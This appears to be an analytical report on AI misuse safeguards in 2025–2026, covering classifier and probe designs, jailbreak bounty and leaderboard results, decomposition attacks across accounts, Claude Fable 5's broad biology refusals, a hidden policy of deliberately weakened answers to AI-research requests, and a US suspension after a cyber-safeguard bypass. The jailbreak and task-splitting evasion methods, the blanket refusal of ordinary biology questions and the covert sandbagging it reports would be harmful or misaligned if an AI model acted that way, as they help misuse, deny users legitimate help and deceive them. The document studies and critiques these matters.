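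Probes need very little computation. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. When they replayed about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, about 1.4 percent of the attacks got past the best probe, which nearly matched a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the two together did better than either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

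In the final system, a probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic. A classifier then scores those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A low score from the classifier can therefore cancel a high score from the probe. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

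### What the attackers found

Anthropic tested the four systems in much the same way. It had people try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A language model graded the answers, and an attack succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half as high as one from an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues classed a single attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions as a high-risk vulnerability.

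| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

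Four attacks on the 2025 design worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported taking 27 hours on average to find them. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, after 100 hours. No attacker in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight, and high-risk vulnerabilities in it took 33 hours on average to find. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and nobody got all eight answers.

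According to a footnote in the paper, however, experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade therefore had universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters had failed to find, and the final system could have them too.

The counts are also very small. If the final system had been as weak as the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The final system is probably stronger, but this test alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria and replacing half of the eight target questions. The samples should have made the attackers' work easier, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

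The evidence on compute is much firmer. The exchange classifier needs about 40 times as much compute as the final system, and the 2025 design needs almost 30 times as much.

Anthropic ran the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment (one that doesn't affect what users see). It flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic compares this with 0.38 percent in 2025, a fall of 87 percent. Most of the fall probably came from better training or different thresholds rather than the new architecture, since the 2025 design refused only 0.073 percent once Cunningham and colleagues had rebuilt it, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

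### Fifty thousand flags a day

At a flag rate of 0.05 percent, the system interrupts one exchange in 2,000, which most users would hardly notice. The rate matters more to whoever has to decide what to do about the flags, because they come from all users.

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Suppose its classifier flags 0.05 percent of all exchanges and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones.

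| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 49,910 | 99,949,990 | 99,999,900 |
| Total | 50,000 | 99,950,000 | 100,000,000 |

The system flags 50,000 exchanges a day, of which 90, or 0.18 percent, are harmful. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges with the same number of flags would raise that share only to 0.2 percent. For half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag no more than 90 harmless exchanges a day, or about one in every 1.1 million harmless exchanges.

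The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful exchanges. With 10,000 a day instead of 100, 18 percent of the flags would be correct. But attempts to build weapons are presumably rare, so 100 seems closer to the truth for this operation.

Such a classifier can still be good at blocking. It stops 90 of 100 harmful exchanges, but it also interrupts 49,910 harmless conversations, some of them important to the people having them. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against the user. If the provider reported every flagged user to the police, more than 99 percent of the reports would be wrong. If employees spent two minutes checking each flag, they would need almost 1,700 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people.

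### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed its own tests and paid the attackers. The UK AI Security Institute has tested many companies' safeguards and, by the end of 2025, had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tried. But the effort required had grown. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the biological safeguards of one leading model and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would take far longer, and it credits the progress partly to added layers such as Constitutional Classifiers.

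Seven hours may well stop a lone amateur, the person a model would help most, but it would not stop a government or a well-funded group.

Protection of this kind seems to cover little beyond the operation a company built it for. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The institute's two reasons are that companies often build an extra classifier for only one category, and that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. The first reason may matter most. Hacking has many legitimate uses, yet by 2026 the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

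In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours bounty hunters spend attacking a safeguard by hand are therefore a poor guide to how long it will withstand automated attacks.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four companies' models in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts put together. It calls a combination universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five fields, including biology.

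| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the result as a floor because the test covered only a sample of attacks. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including the institute's new technique. The zeros therefore show only that two companies have blocked the easy attacks.

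Biology was again a partial exception. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

The differences between companies in how well they block these requests are a bigger problem for the rule than the failures of any one classifier. Someone whom Claude refuses can try another model, so even a company that enforces its own rule almost perfectly may have little effect on what a persistent person can find out if a comparably capable model will answer.

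### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's design is similar. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then reasons about where a flagged answer falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, other classifiers monitor the model's activations and can pause an answer partway through while a separate check runs.

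In biology, OpenAI's monitoring system had a recall of 94.8 percent overall, 87.7 percent when judged on prompts and 89.7 percent when judged on the model's answers. Overall recall in cybersecurity was 80.6 percent. OpenAI deliberately made the test set hard, with borderline cases from real traffic, so everyday recall may be higher. OpenAI also had red-teamers attempt six new tasks based on novel biological threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the key prompts.

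These numbers can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measured what share of a prepared test set its monitors caught, while Anthropic counted what paid attackers could find in a given number of tries. To compare the two companies, a regulator would have to run the same test on both, as FAR.AI did.

The model's training to refuse is a separate layer. Without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 percent of the most severe biology prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5 (95.8 percent). But it wrongly refused only 1.1 percent of harmless biology prompts, down from 8.3 percent. If the model's failures and the monitors' failures were independent, the two layers together would miss about 0.057 × 0.052, or 0.3 percent. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because a wording that gets past one layer may also get past the other. The two figures also come from different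 test sets. OpenAI trains the layers separately to reduce the overlap in their failures.

### A forbidden task in harmless parts

All of these classifiers depend on the forbidden operation happening somewhere they can detect it. But a user, like the train passenger, could divide the task into parts, in this case questions that a student might ask. Even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would let every question through, since none breaks the rule. A stricter threshold would block the students too.

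Researchers have begun to measure divided harmful tasks separately from ordinary jailbreaks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each divided into about six steps that are meant to look harmless on their own. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) also treats divided tasks as a separate threat, and gives a monitor credit for flagging any one of the parts.

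One reply is that biology is hard to divide up in this way. Someone has to know enough to choose the right questions and notice wrong answers. OpenAI expects that an attacker would also need repeated, tailored help with failed experiments, and would ask for it over many conversations. This argument is reasonable for novices today, but it is weaker for experts and will weaken further as other models get better at planning the work.

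The stronger reply is to monitor the whole account. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, first automatically and sometimes by hand, looking for patterns such as repeated attempts to get practical help beyond what its policy allows. It can then apply stricter blocking to the account, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

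Looking at accounts also makes the flags more informative. In the example above, suppose that 5 million users each send 20 harmless exchanges a day, and that each exchange has an independent 0.05 percent chance of being flagged. On average, fewer than one user a day would collect three flags. Real flags are not independent, though. A virologist could collect three in a morning of ordinary work, so someone still has to check what the account is for. OpenAI itself calls enforcement by account a coarse tool. Such enforcement also revives Mowshowitz's worry about surveillance, because the provider has to assess a person's history as well as a single message.

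Account monitoring works only if the provider can tell which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it can't. A monitor that can group all the requests serving one task can track what the user has obtained and withhold the last part, but it can't do this when the requests come from accounts the provider cannot connect. Grouping requests more loosely doesn't solve the problem, because the monitor then combines questions from unrelated people and blocks some of them for a task that nobody is attempting.

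The researchers tested ten defences on 91 tasks. As a control, they used more than 11,000 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. They allowed a defence to block at most 1 percent of those harmless requests and 0.5 percent of other traffic. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks.

A computer could check the results of all 91 tasks, which isn't true of laboratory work. An attacker who assembles a protocol from separate answers may learn only after weeks of work that two of them don't fit together, and asking for help then creates another chance of detection. The result probably overstates the danger for pathogens, but the weak point applies to any divided task. Sun and colleagues suggest linking accounts reliably, imposing a cost for opening new ones, or controlling how people use the answers. The first two would make it harder for anyone, including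 biologists, to use a chatbot anonymously. A chatbot provider can do little about the third, although a company that makes DNA to order can still check what a customer is trying to buy.

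## Biology questions in Claude Fable 5: what blocking cost its users

The weapons classifiers that Anthropic tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5 interrupted very little ordinary traffic. When the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it used a much broader classifier that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic has since narrowed the block and given some scientists a way to bypass it. It also had to apologise for a separate restriction that it had hidden from users.

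### Why Anthropic blocked so widely

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, but it has extra safeguards and was released to everyone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. People who used Anthropic's own apps got an answer and a notice that another model had written it. Developers who connected their software to Fable 5 got a refusal unless they had set up this fallback themselves.

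According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's tests suggested that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find anywhere else. A more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, so Anthropic could either hold the model back from everyone until then or release it with a crude classifier that frustrated biologists. It chose the crude classifier because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

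Anthropic classifies biology requests as clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless or clearly harmless. It meant to block all harmful and dual-use requests, plus a safety margin that at launch included many questions a patient or school pupil might ask.

The decision depended on Anthropic's own estimate of the danger, which outsiders have had little chance to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the company's later assessment of chemical and biological risks, objects that the assessment relied largely on subjective evidence. Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological ones. An independent review might find the danger greater than Anthropic thinks, or smaller, in which case biologists are losing access for little benefit.

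### What users lost

Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's early data, at least 95 percent of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. An average like this can hide a serious problem for a few people. Suppose 1,000 people hold one session each, and the 40 biologists among them all get a fallback. Then 96 percent of sessions run normally, but those 40 people never get to use the model they chose.

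Reporters at The Verge asked Fable 5 everyday questions. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell*, which retells their article, lists hay fever, asthma medicine, antibiotic resistance and Ebola among the topics that Fable 5 declined. Fable 5 answered "what is cancer" and "what is DNA". When it declined, Opus 4.8 usually gave an accurate answer. Clinicians were probably affected too, since Anthropic later promised that Fable 5 would give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks.

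Companies that test AI models had similar trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that one of them, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. In Vals AI's results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable refused, and 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied correct answers to about 38 percent of the test, and developers without this fallback lost those marks. Users who had it lost very little on exam questions.

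The loss may be larger in long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on extended work, Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks, sometimes handing over to Opus 4.8 halfway through. It passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6 percent of those that involved Opus, though the science tasks that triggered the fallback may have been harder. Developers could also mistake Opus's work for Fable's if they didn't check the logs, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer.

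Drug researchers had a particular reason to be annoyed. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic promoted the launch by saying that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster and produced promising candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Scientists who then bought access to Fable 5 could not use these abilities, because it sent such work to Opus.

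### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's list of rules, called its constitution, which now describes the permitted uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It also checked that the classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its tests. Users could now expect Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms and teach biology.

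If the tests resembled real use, about 85 percent of the earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. That is a very high error rate, though Anthropic blocked those requests deliberately. Since Opus 4.8 could answer most simple questions, a patient who wanted to understand a blood test probably lost little during those two months. A US export order also made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for part of that time.

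An 85 percent reduction would leave about 150 of every 1,000 earlier fallbacks, but the announcement doesn't give the number of those that are mistakes. It also doesn't give the rate at which the new classifier misses harmful requests, so readers can't tell whether fewer interruptions came with weaker protection. Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the same improvement more narrowly, as 85 percent fewer flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a virologist may have noticed no change.

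### When a medicine and a weapon need the same work

Fable 5 still fell back for most professional research, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic gives two examples to show why better rules alone can't solve this. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash.

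In both cases the useful work includes a step that a poisoner or weapon maker might also want to perform. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask how to grow the same virus, in the same words, and need the same answer. This is one operation because the input and the result are identical, and the two people differ only in what they do afterwards. The safety margin can shrink as the classifier gets better at telling similar requests apart, but no classifier can separate identical requests.

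Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes to a harmless type of virus that carries genes into cells would affect the assembly of its outer shell. According to pharmaphorum, the company called the results promising for gene therapy but warned that the same ability could help someone design dangerous viruses.

Falling back to a weaker model is a partial solution because users get worse help instead of none. A toxicologist can still discuss snake venom with Opus, for example. But this works only while the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous, and the weaker models keep improving.

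### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Opus 5, which replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology, needed no biology fallback of its own, but its successor did. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's and hands dual-use requests down to Opus 5. Results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show why. In a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 percent, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to vetted organisations, scored 79.1 percent. Anthropic extended its restriction to the cheaper model once that model had the ability, whereas a rule that named particular models would soon have missed it.

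Fable 5.2, the current version, still sends a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research or drug development. Outside biology, users seem to lose little. On a scientific computing test, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened.

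Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A virologist who attaches a grant proposal and asks only for help with the budget could therefore trigger a fallback to Opus. The conversation then stays there until the user switches back, and the original request may set off the classifiers again.

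Anthropic charges customers who pay by usage for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It charges for these to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. If the fallback is on, the customer pays for Opus's answer as well. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage because, it says, its false positive rates are lower in biology. The lower rate does little to help toxicologists, because Anthropic deliberately blocks the category that includes their ordinary work.

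### Rules about an operation and a person

A provider can treat identical requests differently by finding out who sent them. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted users access to Mythos, the same model as Fable but with looser biology safeguards. Organisations that do legitimate life sciences research can apply to use Mythos for their own research and development. The safeguards in other fields stay in place.

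At launch, Anthropic's rule was roughly that Fable 5 does not help anyone with virology. With verified access, the rule is that a model of this ability helps with virology if a vetted organisation asks. A vaccine researcher can now get an answer that a terrorist can't, because the decision uses facts from outside the conversation. This approach suits biology better than journalism, since most biologists work for institutions that can vouch for them.

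Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and reported on 27 August that it had enrolled the first participants. In the same announcement it offered scientists 10,000 free or cheap subscriptions, but biologists and chemists who took one would still be limited to Opus-class models. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to admit more partners at home and abroad. A vaccine laboratory in Europe therefore had to wait, regardless of its safety record. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement what the government checks or whether it can reject an applicant.

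OpenAI publishes more of its conditions. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use its main models with fewer restrictions. Applicants must prove their identity and describe research that fits their institution's mission. They may then use the models only for approved purposes, which can include developing vaccines and drugs. Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

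Because a vetted organisation may still employ untrustworthy people, OpenAI's contract asks for controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for handling threats from staff. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Some operations remain forbidden even to vetted users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a scheme for selected institutions, explains that the models may give more detail in dual-use areas but still block answers associated with weapons.

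Outside groups have proposed finer distinctions. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends rating each tool by risk and checking users according to that rating. A student could then use a low-risk tool without the checks required for a tool that designs viruses. NTI also argues that providing a tool through a monitored online service can widen access as well as control it. Under the companies' present schemes, independent researchers and students with no institution to vouch for them find it much harder to get access than large drug companies do.

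### A restriction that users could not see

Anthropic told biologists when it sent their questions to a weaker model, but it did not tell AI researchers when it weakened the answers they received. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card said that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, and that this would be "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

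The reaction came within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, the critic of model-based regulation, who called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that people who build AI to study cancer would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering others.

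Anthropic apologised and changed course on 10 June, the day after the launch. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what gets past it, so it takes time to make one robust enough. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce very few false positives.

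Anthropic warned that the visible version might wrongly flag more requests. But the company had accepted the same trade-off in biology, where a successful attacker could do far more harm, so secrecy was hard to justify for AI research. Secrecy also makes each mistake more harmful. A researcher who gets a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or use another model, while one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that a good idea doesn't work and see no reason to complain.

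The episode shows that a company can correct its own rules overnight, faster than any legislature could amend a law. Much also depended on Anthropic having disclosed the policy and on a few prominent people reading that paragraph. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic kept it and later added it to Opus 5.5. It now covers a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for training a model across many machines, the design of AI chips and low-level code for certain unusual chips.

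Users who think a classifier has wrongly blocked them have no formal appeal. They can press a "Send feedback" button, and Anthropic uses the reports to improve its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a decision on individual cases. OpenAI's contract lets the company suspend a vetted laboratory's access without a refund, in its "sole discretion".

An independent appeal would matter more when the company that makes the rules competes with the people who have to follow them. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had opened its own biology laboratory. Anthropic decides which other drug developers may use its best model for biology while running a drug programme itself. This is a good reason to have someone else check how it applies the rule, though it doesn't make its worries about weapons insincere.

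### Keeping the prompts for thirty days

A provider can catch someone who splits a forbidden task into many harmless-looking requests only if it keeps the requests long enough to compare them. Before Fable 5, some businesses had zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and answers. On 9 June, Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for Mythos-class models and began keeping the data for 30 days. Nothing changed for consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

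Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Each request may look unimportant on its own. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records their access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

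CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing confidential data with Anthropic conflicted with their privacy obligations. The retention requirement also hindered independent testing. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified reasoning tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the secret questions.

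On 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A business can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. They send any warnings directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

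The arrangement protects a bank's secrets well, and the people who check the alerts already have permission to see the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers must staff the alert queue and pay for the storage. It adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how far back the analysis reaches, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could evade it by spreading requests over a longer period.

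Warning the customer is useful if the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, but much less so if the culprit is the customer itself, such as a front company seeking help with a pathogen. Anthropic can reduce this danger by choosing carefully which businesses are eligible. Separate storage might also make it harder to link requests that one attacker sends through several companies. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found this weakness in defences against divided tasks.

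Anthropic is letting eligible businesses use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until its new safeguards are ready, although it argued in June that it could not detect some attacks without stored data. Vetted security teams that already had zero retention can also keep it for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's page on the model mentions no such exception for life scientists. The June retention policy still applies to individual subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

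## Exploit code: when a government stopped the whole model

Anthropic also restricts cybersecurity work in Fable 5. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got past one of these restrictions, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners any access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government was worried about hacking, but its order applied to everything the two models could do, including translating letters. Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off worldwide.

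### Four classes of cyber work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider could abuse. An exploit is code that abuses such a flaw, for instance to take control of a computer. Attackers and defenders work with both, so Anthropic sorts cyber operations into four classes, mainly by how useful they are to each side.

| Class | Examples | Anthropic's aim for Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
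| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; sending stolen data to an attacker's computer | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (an authorised trial attack); developing an exploit; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
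| Benign | Debugging; fixing a known flaw; analysing logs after an attack | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited operations, such as evading detection software, but Anthropic judges that attackers gain far more from them. The high-risk operations are ordinary work for security professionals. A penetration tester with a client's permission may break into a network the same way a criminal would. As with the vaccine researcher and the terrorist, the model can't tell the two apart from the conversation alone.

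Game cheating, captcha solving and theft from cryptocurrency wallets sound like hacking but are not on the list. Anthropic leaves them to other classifiers or doesn't restrict them.

The launch classifier seemed to work well against attackers. According to The Hacker News (2026), it stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in an internal test, though the testers did not try to evade the classifier. An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques and found that the model complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests.

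### Why finding a flaw differs from exploiting it

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, but they can often fix it without breaking into anything. Security researchers have long held that defenders gain more from responsibly published reports of flaws than attackers do, and the US government has agreed. An attacker who reads such a report still has to build an exploit, which takes skill and time. If a model builds the exploit automatically, every published report or patch could give criminals a head start. Anthropic therefore wanted Fable 5 to help with some of the work of finding flaws, but not to help exploit them.

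The two operations are hard to separate when someone has to prove that a flaw is real, because the usual proof is a short piece of code that triggers it. A rule against exploits has to specify whether such a demonstration counts as one, and this question became important in June.

Anthropic also wanted to block "high-uplift" finding, the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Whether an answer is forbidden therefore depends partly on how good competing models are. Anthropic uses the same measure to grade jailbreaks, and illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a user had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell at that time, the result would have given an attacker something new, but the same operation today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw.

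Under this definition, the rule doesn't forbid what people can easily do elsewhere, but it is harder to enforce. A classifier reads a request and an answer, and neither shows what a rival's model would have found. In practice, Anthropic uses difficulty as a substitute and tries to block the discovery of very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify.

The boundary also tends to move toward permitting more. Once one widely available model can find a certain kind of flaw, other providers can argue that their models should be allowed to find it too, so the least cautious provider could set the limit for everyone. And even when other models could find a flaw, nobody may have used them to look for it, so a model that searches faster or more cheaply can help an attacker even if it finds nothing the others couldn't.

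### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Officials had learned of a report describing how Amazon researchers got past a safeguard and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of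 curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed online.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), all of them US organisations. The model with weaker safeguards came back first. Access at this stage depended on who the users were, much as in a verified access scheme.

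On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new ones extraordinarily strong, although the order had treated the old ones as inadequate.

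### Whether the danger justified the order

The letter justified the order by the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a more specific account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly turned to export controls after Anthropic refused.

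Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

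Security professionals mostly sided with Anthropic in public. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director that about 100 people signed. The signers complained that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (The Next Web, *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers, who probably have models almost as powerful (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*).

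Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence about the bypass, and it suggests that attackers gained little or nothing. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. The tests also cover only what the Amazon researchers obtained, and a government might reasonably fear that the same bypass could produce something worse. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the same model without the strong safeguards, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Officials had good reason to investigate quickly, but they have given much less reason for stopping every use of both models while they did so.

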